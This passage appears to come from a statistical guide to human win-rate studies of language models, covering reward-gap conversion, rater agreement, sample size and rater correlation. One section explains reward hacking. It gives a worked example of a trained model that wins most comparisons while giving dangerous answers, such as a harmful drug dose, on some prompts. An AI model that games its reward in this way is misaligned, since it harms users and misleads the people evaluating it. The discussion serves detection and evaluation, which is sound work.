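$$\mu \approx \sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}\;\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

So the table's gaps are too small by a factor that grows with the spread $s$, and the win rate alone doesn't contain $s$.

### Finding the spread from agreement

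Researchers can estimate the spread from how often raters agree. As in the previous section, $2A-1$ equals $(2P-1)^2$ for a comparison on which each rater prefers the new output with probability $P$. Under Bradley-Terry, $2P-1$ equals $\tanh(g/2)$, a curve that runs from −1 to 1. Averaging over all comparisons gives

$$2A - 1 = \text{average of } \tanh^2(g/2)$$

If every gap were zero, A would be one half. Large gaps in either direction raise it, so raters can agree often even when two models are equal on average, as long as each model is clearly better on some prompts.

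The next table gives the spread that produces each agreement rate when the mean gap is near zero. The values of $s$ come from numerical integration, and the other columns from the formula above.

| Agreement rate A | Spread s | Factor √(1 + πs²/8) | Mean gap implied by a 58% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.37 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 1.97 | 0.63 |

Numerical integration is worth the small extra effort here. *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution* (2026) gives exact expressions for the averages of $P$ and $P^2$, which can be used to calculate agreement, but they involve special functions. Daunizeau's simple formula for the variance of $P$ gives a spread of 1.85 at 65 percent agreement, whereas the correct value is 1.5.

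In the DPO study, the log-odds of the 58 percent win rate is 0.32. Volunteers agreed 65 percent of the time, so $s$ is about 1.5. The factor is therefore √(1 + 3.1416 × 2.25 / 8) = 1.37, and the mean gap is about 0.44. As a check, numerical integration over gaps with a mean of 0.44 and a spread of 1.5 gives a win rate of 57.7 percent and agreement of 65.4 percent. On these figures, DPO's summary had the higher true reward in about 62 percent of comparisons, close to the 65 percent from the latent-truth model.

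The 0.44 estimate is rough. The agreement rate could plausibly have been between 57 and 73 percent, which corresponds to spreads from 0.9 to 2.4 and mean gaps from 0.37 to 0.58. Sampling error in the win rate matters more. Even if all 272 judgments were independent, its interval of 52 to 64 percent would correspond to mean gaps from about 0.12 to 0.78.

The normal distribution is also an assumption. The latent-truth model with 65 percent agreement in effect assumes that every gap is either +1.23 or −1.23, and it gives a mean gap of 0.36 for the same data. The choice of model matters much more for high-temperature PPO, which won 17 percent of judgments with 87 percent agreement. Direct conversion gives −1.6, the latent-truth model −2.0, and the normal model about −3.7. Raters choose the better summary almost every time whether it leads by 4 units or by 7, so lopsided verdicts are a poor guide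 to the size of the largest gaps. This correction isn't available for the SFT comparisons because they have no agreement rate.

### What the conversion can't supply

Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed unit, so a gap of 0.44 is relative to the noise of a particular group of raters. If every true reward doubled and raters became twice as noisy, the probability of every verdict would stay the same. If raters decided three in ten verdicts by coin toss, a 58 percent win rate would fall to 55.6 percent, and the gap calculated directly from it would fall from 0.32 to 0.22, even though neither model had changed.

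Careless raters distort rankings much less than they distort the estimated gaps in reward. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated ranking items by paired comparison, a method that schools use to grade essays. At moderate noise, replacing 30 percent of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking. Researchers can therefore tolerate some careless raters when they only want to know which model is better, but not when they compare the size of a gap across studies, because the difference may come from the raters.

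A win rate also doesn't determine the level of the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the comparison unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the optimal model either. The mean gap is the difference between the two models' average rewards on the study's prompts, so it can be the same whether both models are excellent or useless.

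The cancellation depends on showing the two outputs side by side. Medical trials usually can't make the equivalent comparison because each patient receives only one treatment. *Who's Winning?* (2026) discusses a resulting puzzle, Hand's paradox, in which the chance that a given patient would do better on the new treatment can differ from the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one. Suppose an old model earns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and a new one earns 2, 3 and 0. The new model wins on two of the three prompts. If each of its outputs were instead compared with every output from the old model, it would win 3 pairings, tie 2 and lose 4, for a win rate of 44 percent with ties counted as half.

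Bradley-Terry also requires preferences to be transitive. If A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's and B's is 0.41 higher than C's, then A's must be 0.81 higher than C's, and A must beat C 69 percent of the time. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time, no set of rewards fits. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that pairwise comparisons often break transitivity and that researchers have criticized Bradley-Terry rankings for this reason.

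Loops can appear in win rates even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly on every prompt. Let three models earn these rewards on three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Model C | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

B beats A on two prompts out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. Each winner has a win rate of 67 percent, but all three models have the same average reward. A study with only two of the models would show one of these wins and could not reveal the loop.

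*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that a win rate can be estimated without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, so the win rate is still valid if that model is wrong. Researchers need the model only to convert the win rate into a difference in reward.

### When people want different things

The conversion treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies disagreement caused by "hidden context", meaning information missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. Its main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the company trains on users'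 preferences, the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of welfare when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20 percent gain 10, mentioning it raises average welfare by 1.2 units. But if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, the answer that leaves it out wins 80 percent of the judgments.

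Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average win rate against the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. The two can differ when some outputs divide people much more than others. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A larger study would estimate the 80 percent more precisely but would not reveal the 1.2.

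Hidden context also arises when raters apply different criteria. Bai and colleagues released a dataset in which some judgments are of helpfulness and others of harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for under 4 percent of the prompts, the model trained on helpfulness for 52 percent, and the combined model for 25 percent. A win rate mixes criteria in the same way when the raters don't share a definition of "better".

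### Reward hacking and a win rate with the wrong sign

A win-rate study after preference optimization also bears on a safety question: did training improve the true reward, or only the stand-in for it? Researchers call the stand-in a proxy and the failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, which for a language model means its way of choosing outputs, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

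$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 unit to the owner if cleaned. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the robot earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Skalse and colleagues found that such safe proxies are rare. When all randomized policies are allowed, almost any proxy that differs from the true reward in more than scale is hackable.

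A definition that nearly every proxy fails can't tell a developer whether a particular training run went wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the trained policy with the base policy it started from. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's outputs, which excludes proxies that were never reasonable. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base:

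$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on RLHF, among other settings, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training on the proxy without a penalty for drifting from the base model lowered this score to 9.16, while training with the usual penalty, at its best setting, raised it to 16.81. They could measure the drop because the larger model supplied the "true" score. No such model is available for real users, so the natural substitute is a human win rate against the base model.

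DPO's 58 percent win rate came from comparisons with PPO, another trained model, so it doesn't show whether DPO improved on the model it started from. The closest test in that study compared PPO with SFT, since PPO's training started from an SFT model. The volunteers preferred PPO in 57 percent of those judgments, which converts directly to a reward gap of 0.28.

Even with the right opponent, a model can win more than half of its comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose training makes a model slightly better than the base model on 90 percent of prompts, with a reward gap of +0.6, and much worse on the other 10 percent, with a gap of −8, perhaps because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.26.

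| Prompts | Reward gap | Chance of winning | Points added to the win rate | Contribution to the mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.6 | 64.6% | 58.1 | +0.54 |
| 10% | −8 | 0.03% | 0.0 | −0.80 |
| All | | | **58.1%** | **−0.26** |

The new model wins 58 percent of the judgments, like DPO, but its average true reward has fallen. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition this is reward hacking, provided the model was trained on a reasonable proxy. Correcting for spread makes the estimate worse. The raters in this example would agree 59 percent of the time, which implies a spread of about 1 and a corrected mean gap of +0.39, when the true mean gap is negative. The correction fails because the formula assumes a symmetrical spread, and these gaps have a long tail on one side.

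This happens because a comparison counts as at most one loss, however large the gap. If the bad answers were ten times worse, with a gap of −80, the win rate would still be 58.1 percent, but the mean gap would be −7.5.

A small study couldn't determine from its verdicts whether the mean gap is negative. Of 272 judgments, about 27 would fall on the bad prompts, and the new model would almost certainly lose all of them. If the gap on those prompts were −4 instead of −8, it would still lose all 27 about 61 percent of the time, but the mean gap would be +0.14. The mean is negative only if the bad answers are worse by more than 5.4 units, and 27 straight losses are compatible with a gap above or below that threshold.

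Some researchers would say that average reward is the wrong target. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate should be the only evaluation in preference learning. It proves that only a form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how common each prompt and answer is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies a method that samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It calls win rate the more natural goal in many situations, but also shows that a reward model that makes few mistakes about which answer wins can still lead to a large loss of average true reward.

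The disagreement is about whether the size of a reward difference means anything beyond the choices people make. A bad summary of a Reddit post wastes a few seconds, so the win rate is a sensible target there and converting it to a reward difference matters little. For medical or legal advice, a developer who cares about harm already believes that some losses matter more than others, and needs more information than a choice between two answers provides.

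Asking raters how much better an answer is recovers some information about the size of the reward gap. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model graded verdicts by placing cut-off points along the scale of reward gaps, so that a small gap usually produces "slightly better" and a larger one "significantly better". They learn the cut-offs from the data, and their trained models' predictions were within one grade of the human verdict about 85 percent of the time. The top grade, "significantly better", still has no upper limit, so it covers both a gap of 4 and a gap of 80.

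*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a human evaluation with five possible verdicts, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Counting strong and weak preferences differently did not change how the models ranked. Before choosing, each annotator also scored both answers separately from 1 to 5 and could label common kinds of failure, which would help more in the example above. A study that recorded dangerous answers this way would find about 27 from the new model and few or none from the old one, as well as a win rate of 58 percent.

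## Deciding how many comparisons to collect

To plan a study, a researcher needs to know how many judgments are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The coin examples covered only a true win rate of 55 percent. A short formula gives the number for other win rates, provided the judgments are independent.

### The sample-size formula

If two models are equally good, the win rate from $n$ judgments varies around one half with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level finds a difference when the observed rate is more than $z_1 = 1.96$ standard errors from one half. If the new model's true margin is $m$, the observed rate varies around $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ instead, with almost the same standard error. A normally distributed quantity exceeds a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80 percent of the time. So the study has 80 percent power when $\tfrac{1}{2}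 + m$ lies $z_2 = 0.84$ standard errors beyond the test's threshold. The margin has to span both distances, which gives $m = (z_1 + z_2)/(2\sqrt{n})$, or

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{4m^2}$$

For 90 percent power, $z_2$ is 1.28. The formula gives about $1.96/m^2$ comparisons at 80 percent power and $2.63/m^2$ at 90 percent. The 1.96 matches $z_1$ only by coincidence.

| Margin to detect | Win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
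|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 3 points | 53% | 2,180 | 2,919 |
| 5 points | 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 8 points | 58% | 307 | 410 |
| 10 points | 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 15 points | 65% | 87 | 117 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed, and going from 80 to 90 percent power adds about a third. The figures are approximate, and the error is largest in the bottom row. An exact binomial test can only reject at whole numbers of wins, so its power against a 65 percent win rate is about 75 percent with 87 judgments and passes 80 percent at about 90 judgments.

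*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested whether model judges favor their own answers to medical questions, calculated that detecting a win rate of 65 percent with 90 percent power would require 114 observations. A common alternative, the arcsine approximation, gives the same figure. The target win rate affects the sample size far more than the choice of approximation does, since a target of 55 percent would have required about nine times as many observations.

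Small studies usually start with a fixed number of judgments, so it is more useful to calculate the smallest difference they can detect. Solving the formula for the margin gives $1.40/\sqrt{n}$ at 80 percent power.

| Judgments | Smallest detectable difference | Reward gap, direct conversion | Mean reward gap if raters agree 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 points | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 9.9 points | 0.40 | 0.55 |
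| 300 | 8.1 points | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 6.3 points | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The third column is the log-odds of the win rate. The fourth is the third multiplied by 1.37, which corrects for reward gaps that vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, as described in the previous section. With 272 independent judgments, as in the DPO comparison, the smallest detectable difference is 8.5 percentage points.

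A one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, would need about a fifth fewer judgments than a two-sided test. It is a poor choice after preference optimization because training can also make a model worse.

### Which margin goes into the formula

The margin in the formula is the one observed in the raters' choices, which rater error has already reduced. A researcher who expects a 58 percent win rate because a similar study found one should therefore enter 8 points. Multiplying the resulting number of comparisons by the agreement penalty of $1/(2A-1)$ would count the same disagreement twice.

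The penalty for rater disagreement applies when the target is the share of prompts on which the new model is truly better. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a model that is better on 60 percent of prompts, using raters who agree 70 percent of the time. The true margin of 10 points shrinks to 6.3 points in the raters' verdicts, so the study needs 491 judgments instead of 196. If the researcher had measured the 6.3 points in earlier rater data and then applied the penalty, the plan would call for 1,227 judgments, two and a half times as many as needed.

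Targets stated as a reward gap need a similar check, because the win rate also depends on how much the gap varies across prompts. A gap of 0.3 on every prompt gives a win rate of 57.4 percent, which takes about 354 judgments to detect. If the gap averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the win rate is only 55.4 percent, which takes about 660 judgments.

### How small earlier studies were

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a preference study. If 65 percent of people prefer one of two dialogue systems, a study with 100 people has a more than 80 percent chance of producing a significant result, while a study with 25 people has about a 30 percent chance.

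A survey of human evaluations at a major 2019 conference covered 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which people rated outputs on a scale. Of the comparisons, 69 percent used 100 items or fewer, and only 18 percent used more than 200. The most common design had three workers rate each of 100 items. In simulations with typical variation between workers and items, this design had too little power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unusually consistent workers, it would miss a difference of 0.05. These thresholds don't carry over directly to win rates because the workers rated outputs instead of choosing between them.

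Low power also distorts significant results. With 100 judgments, a new model has to win at least 61 for its advantage to be significant. If its true win rate is 55 percent, every significant win overstates its margin over 50 percent by at least a factor of two, because the true margin is 5 points and the smallest significant one is 11. If the true rate is 52 percent, about 12 percent of significant results favor the wrong model (calculated from the binomial distribution). Card and colleagues call these errors of magnitude and of sign, and point out that a literature made up of significant results from small studies would contain many of both.

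They recommend estimating power by simulation, which is easy to do for a win rate. The researcher assumes a true rate, draws thousands of simulated studies of the planned size, runs the intended test on each and counts how many find a difference in the right direction. For independent judgments, the results match the tables above. Simulation can also include features the formula ignores, such as raters with different habits.

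Calculating power after a study from the observed win rate is not recommended, because it only restates the p-value. A result exactly on the 5 percent threshold always has an "observed power" of about 50 percent, however many judgments were collected.

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) examined how much improving rater agreement would help, using crowdworkers' ratings of machine translations on a scale from 0 to 100. In the 2019 data, the standard deviation was 19.3 points for real differences in quality between translations and 21.4 points for disagreement between people rating the same translation. Removing all the disagreement would cut the number of judgments needed by a factor of 2.2, but detecting a 1-point difference between two systems would still take at least 10,000. The top five Chinese-to-English systems that year were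 within 3 points of each other.

Even with perfect raters, a win-rate study would need 196 judgments to detect a model that is better on 60 percent of prompts, because the winner changes from prompt to prompt.

Wei and Jia also found that an automatic metric, BERTScore, picked the better of two translation systems about as reliably as 600 human judgments per system. The error in a human average is mostly chance and shrinks as judgments accumulate, but a metric's errors are systematic, so the metric is more reliable only when there are few human judgments. For summaries, no metric came close to expert raters at any number of judgments.

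Shaib and colleagues (2024) found in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that fewer than 100 examples were enough to show clear preferences between news summarization systems. This fits the formula if the systems were far apart, since a 14-point margin is detectable with 100 judgments.

### How large the margins usually are

The best evidence on typical margins is Lee's 2026 preprint, which uses two public sources of human preferences. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. MT-Bench has a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and explicit rubrics. Lee dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with enough votes, at least 200 for Chatbot Arena. The sample sizes below are for 90 percent power.

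| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 32.1 points | 28.5 points |
| Judgments needed at the median | 26 | 32 |
| Margin at the 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 18.7 points |
| Judgments needed at the 25th percentile | 73 | 75 |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Judgments needed at the 10th percentile | 395 | 1,175 |
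| Near-ties (margin of 10 points or less) | 6 pairs (17.6%) | 3 pairs (20.0%) |
| Median margin among near-ties | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Judgments needed for the median near-tie | 506 | 1,878 |

Most of these pairs are easy to tell apart. Lee attributes this to selection, since comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. A preference-optimized model is usually much closer to the model it started from than two arbitrary leaderboard models are to each other, so the bottom rows are probably the better guide for a study of training.

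However, the bottom rows are based on nine pairs of models. Lee's 95 percent interval for the 10th-percentile margin on MT-Bench runs from 0.7 to 23 points, so the number of judgments needed could be anywhere from more than 50,000 to about 50. Observed margins are also too large on average when the true margins are tiny. With 200 judgments, two identical models would show an average gap of about 2.8 points in one direction or the other.

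Lee found near-ties in other kinds of data too. Win rates were within 10 points of one half in 27 of 66 pairs of code-writing models (41 percent) and in 14.2 percent of 5,016 comparisons between image generators. These shares are hard to interpret because both sets include comparisons with as few as ten judgments. With ten judgments, a pair whose true win rate is 20 points from one half has about a one in three chance of looking like a near-tie (calculated from the binomial distribution). Lee's sample sizes for these two sets are also about 25 percent higher than the preprint's formula gives for the stated margins.

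### Why a pilot can't set the sample size

Lee suggests collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, using its margin in the formula to calculate the required number of judgments, and calling the comparison underpowered if that number exceeds the budget. In the worked example, 50 judgments give a win rate of 56 percent, and by the formula, detecting that margin with 90 percent power takes 731 judgments.

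If a pilot of 50 judgments finds a 56 percent win rate, the 95 percent interval is roughly 42 to 70 percent (1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) = 0.14). If the true win rate were 70 percent, the study would need about 67 judgments. The interval also includes 50 percent, where no number of judgments would be enough to detect a difference, and win rates at which the new model is worse. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take a pilot of about 1,070 judgments, more than the planned study itself would need.

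The error is serious when the true margin is small. If the margin is 3 points, a study needs 2,919 judgments for 90 percent power. But about 39 percent of 50-judgment pilots would show a win rate of 56 percent or more, suggesting that 731 judgments or fewer are enough. A study of 731 judgments would have about 37 percent power. Researchers who go ahead only when the pilot looks promising will tend to base their study size on these overestimates of the margin.

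Pilots are better suited to tasks that don't require knowing the margin precisely. Lee also describes using them for one such task, screening for effect size. If 40 of 50 pilot judgments favor the new model, the interval is about 69 to 91 percent, so a small study will be enough. A pilot also shows how often raters choose a tie, how long each judgment takes and whether people understand the question.

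### Choosing the smallest margin worth detecting

A pilot can't supply the margin, so the researcher has to decide which margin would matter, usually by asking which result would change a decision. A team choosing between two finished models that cost the same to run may not care about a 3-point difference, because it loses little by picking the slightly worse one. If the new model costs twice as much to run, the team might want it only if users prefer it at least 60 percent of the time. The formula gives 196 judgments to tell a 60 percent win rate from 50 percent. Showing that the rate is at least 60 percent is harder, because the whole confidence interval would have to lie above 60 percent.

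A study that tests whether training raised the true reward needs to detect smaller differences, because a single round of training may add only a little, and several small gains can add up over a project. In the DPO study, PPO beat the SFT model by 7 points and DPO beat PPO by 8, while the deliberately poor high-temperature version of PPO lost by 33. A study that can detect only differences of 14 points or more would probably miss gains of 7 or 8 points.

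Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible effects instead of relying on one guess. The next table shows power for a range of win rates, calculated with the binomial distribution.

| Judgments | True margin 3 points | 5 points | 8 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 14% | 31% | 46% |
| 300 | 16% | 39% | 78% | 93% |
| 500 | 25% | 59% | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

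The table shows that a team with a budget of 300 judgments would miss a 5-point difference in win rate three times out of five. The team can find more raters, drop one comparison and use its judgments for another, or run the study as planned and report which differences it could not have detected. Lee recommends reporting the detectable margin next to the win rate, which takes one sentence and lets readers interpret an inconclusive result.

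### Open and curated prompts

A researcher can also try to raise the margin. Lee recommends varied, open-ended prompts for learning how a model will do in real use, and a curated set for ranking models on a small budget. Lee reasons that a curated set has less variation between prompts, so each judgment is more informative.

The evidence for this is mixed. Lee writes that MT-Bench produces larger margins than Chatbot Arena, but in the table above its margins are smaller at all three percentiles. The intervals are wide enough that the two may not differ. Another of Lee's checks supports the claim. In random subsamples of 50 judgments, the median test statistic was 6.56 for MT-Bench and 3.87 for Chatbot Arena. The numbers of subsamples suggest that this check included many more Arena pairs than the 34 in the table.

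The main support is that win rates varied more across prompts on Chatbot Arena than on MT-Bench. For each pair of models that appears in both sources, Lee calculated a win rate for each prompt and then the variance of those win rates. The median variance was 0.102 on Chatbot Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and the median ratio between a pair's two variances was about 1.5.

The two variances in that ratio measure different things. More than 99.9 percent of Arena prompts received only one judgment for a given pair of models, so each of those prompts has a win rate of 0 or 1. The Arena variance therefore combines differences between prompts with disagreement between people, and no analysis can separate them. MT-Bench has several judgments per prompt, so Lee could separate out the disagreement, which was 0.015. Adding it back raises the MT-Bench variance to 0.081 and lowers the ratio to about 1.3.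 The remaining difference also reveals little about the prompts. The total variance of a win-or-lose verdict is always $w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the win rate, so it is lower only when the winner won more often.

Choosing which prompts to test can still raise the margin. Suppose both models do equally well on half of users' prompts because those prompts are easy, and the new model wins 60 percent of judgments on the rest. Its overall win rate is 55 percent, which takes 785 judgments to detect. A study of only the harder half needs 196, but a reader who takes 60 percent as the rate for all prompts will think the new model's advantage is twice as large as it is. Lee also warns against using margins from curated benchmarks to plan a study with open-ended prompts.

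Curating prompts also carries a risk that the arithmetic doesn't account for. In the earlier reward hacking example, the new model gave dangerous answers on 10 percent of prompts, and a set chosen for the kind of task that training was meant to improve could easily leave those prompts out.

### Spending more judgments where models differ

Lee also studied whether researchers can get by with fewer judgments by dividing them unevenly among kinds of prompt. Lee measures the evidence in a study by adding up the squared margin of each judgment's prompt. The squared margin is roughly proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a biased coin departs from a fair one. Lee argues that if the evidence is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no allocation beats giving each kind its natural share. If a few kinds hold most of the evidence, it can help to judge a few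 examples of each kind first and then concentrate on the kinds with the largest squared margins.

When Lee replayed this plan on existing votes, it did not help on Chatbot Arena, but on MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7 to 8.1 percent across 15 pairs of models. These results support the advice to keep the natural shares.

The measure of evidence is a poor guide to the sample size, because squaring removes the direction of each margin. If raters prefer the new model 70 percent of the time on half the prompts and 30 percent on the other half, the squared margin is large on every prompt, but the overall win rate is exactly 50 percent. With one judgment on each of many new prompts, the verdicts would look like tosses of a fair coin, so no test could find a difference. Lee's proof that the evidence is sufficient uses a likelihood-ratio test, which requires knowing the margin on each prompt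 in advance.

The average squared margin can be much larger than the square of the overall margin. Under the assumptions of the earlier sections, it equals $(2A-1)/4$, so the volunteers' 65 percent agreement on the DPO comparisons implies 0.075. The square of the 8-point overall margin is 0.0064, about one-twelfth as large. Lee's sample-size formula avoids this problem because it uses the overall margin.

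### What ties do to the sample size

The formula gives the number $n$ of judgments that pick a winner. If a share $t$ of judgments are ties and the researcher drops them, the study has to collect $n/(1-t)$ judgments in total. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent among well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1 percent among near-ties, so ties are more common in the studies that need the most judgments. Detecting 5 points at 80 percent power takes 785 decisive judgments, or about 886 in total at the first rate and 995 at the second.

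Counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same total, about $n/(1-t)$. Scoring ties this way multiplies both the margin and the variance of each judgment by $1-t$, because a tie scores exactly one half. A researcher who puts the smaller margin into the ordinary formula without also reducing the variance gets $n/(1-t)^2$, or 1,261 judgments at a 21.1 percent tie rate.

Lee appears to make this mistake in reporting that counting ties as half wins cuts the 10th-percentile margin from 13.3 to 10.5 points and raises the required number of comparisons from 186 to 300. That drop in the margin implies a tie rate of about 21 percent, so the correct total would be closer to 235, the same as for dropping the ties. The third option, counting ties as losses for the new model, tests a different claim, that people choose the new model more than half the time.

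Card and colleagues describe a closely similar case in comparisons of accuracy. If two classifiers give the same result on 90 percent of 500 test items and one is 2 percentage points more accurate, only the roughly 50 items where they differ help show which is better, and the power is about 25 percent. With 2,000 items, it is nearly 80 percent.

Some researchers avoid ties by making raters choose. If raters who see no difference then guess, their guesses add noise. The margin shrinks by a factor of $1-t$ and the variance doesn't drop, so the study needs $n/(1-t)^2$ judgments. Allowing ties therefore saves about a fifth of the judgments when ties are common and raters call them only when they see no difference. The saving disappears if raters call ties to avoid hard decisions, since a forced choice might have revealed a weak preference.

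### When judgments are not independent

Every number in this section assumes that the judgments are independent. If each prompt has two judgments, a correlation of 0.001 between them adds about one judgment to the 1,051 required for a margin of 5 points. Lee's table gives a requirement of more than 10,000 for the same margin and correlation because it treats all the judgments as a single cluster, with every verdict correlated with every other. Lee calls this assumption conservative, but it is too far from any real design to help with planning.

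Lee's other check is also inconclusive. It compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for correlation within prompts and found no difference, but nearly every Arena prompt had only one judgment, so there was almost no such correlation to detect. The check also ignores repeated votes by the same visitor. In a small study, where 25 people may supply all the judgments, repeated judgments of the same prompt and by the same person matter much more.

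## Dividing the judgments among prompts and raters

The sample-size formula treats 300 judgments as independent, whether they come from 300 people who each judge a different prompt or from three people who all judge the same 100 prompts. The three people provide much less evidence about which model is better. When two people compare the same pair of summaries and one summary is plainly worse, one verdict largely predicts the other. One person's verdicts on different prompts also resemble each other. A rater who likes short answers keeps picking the terser model, so 50 of that rater's verdicts mostly reflect one person's taste.

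### Correlation and variance inflation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. Each judgment is scored 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses, and a group is all the judgments on one prompt or all the judgments by one rater. ρ is the correlation between two judgments from the same group. When ρ is 0, they are no more alike than two judgments picked at random. When ρ is 1, they are always identical, so judgments after the first in a group add no information.

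If a group holds $m$ judgments, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, because every pair adds a covariance. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the group's average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The part in brackets is the variance inflation, also called the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by it gives the effective sample size.

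Prompts and raters have separate correlations, $\rho_p$ and $\rho_r$. If nobody judges the same prompt twice, two judgments can share a prompt or a rater but never both, and the two effects add up. With $m_p$ judgments per prompt and $m_r$ per rater,

$$\text{inflation} = 1 + (m_p - 1)\rho_p + (m_r - 1)\rho_r$$

The agreement rate determines the prompt correlation. For a win rate $w$ and agreement $A$,

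$$\rho_p = \frac{A - [w^2 + (1-w)^2]}{1 - [w^2 + (1-w)^2]}$$

which is the kappa for verdicts recorded by model. With 65 percent agreement and a 58 percent win rate, as in the DPO comparisons, it is (0.65 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.28.

### One rater or several on each prompt

The next table divides 300 judgments in four ways at that correlation, leaving rater effects aside for the moment (arithmetic).

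| Raters per prompt | Prompts | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.00 | 300 | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 150 | 1.28 | 234 | 9.2 points |
| 3 | 100 | 1.56 | 192 | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 60 | 2.13 | 141 | 11.8 points |

Having five raters judge each of 60 prompts uses as many judgments as having one rater judge each of 300, but provides less than half the information. Adding raters can't make up the difference, because the effective sample size never exceeds the number of prompts divided by $\rho_p$, which is about 213 for 60 prompts.

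The loss is larger when raters agree more. If two raters always agree, the second adds nothing to the win-rate estimate. If they agree only as often as chance predicts, a second verdict on a prompt adds as much as a verdict on a new prompt.

Several groups have tested this by simulation. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) simulated workers choosing between two outputs and counted the judgments needed to name the better model with 99.9 percent confidence. When the models were fairly easy to tell apart, one random worker per comparison needed 338 judgments on average. Asking two workers and bringing in a third to settle disagreements took 461, and a majority vote of five took 722. In the hardest setting, the three methods took 4,491, 6,729 and 10,850 judgments. Majority voting needs more judgments partly because it treats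 a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split as the same result.

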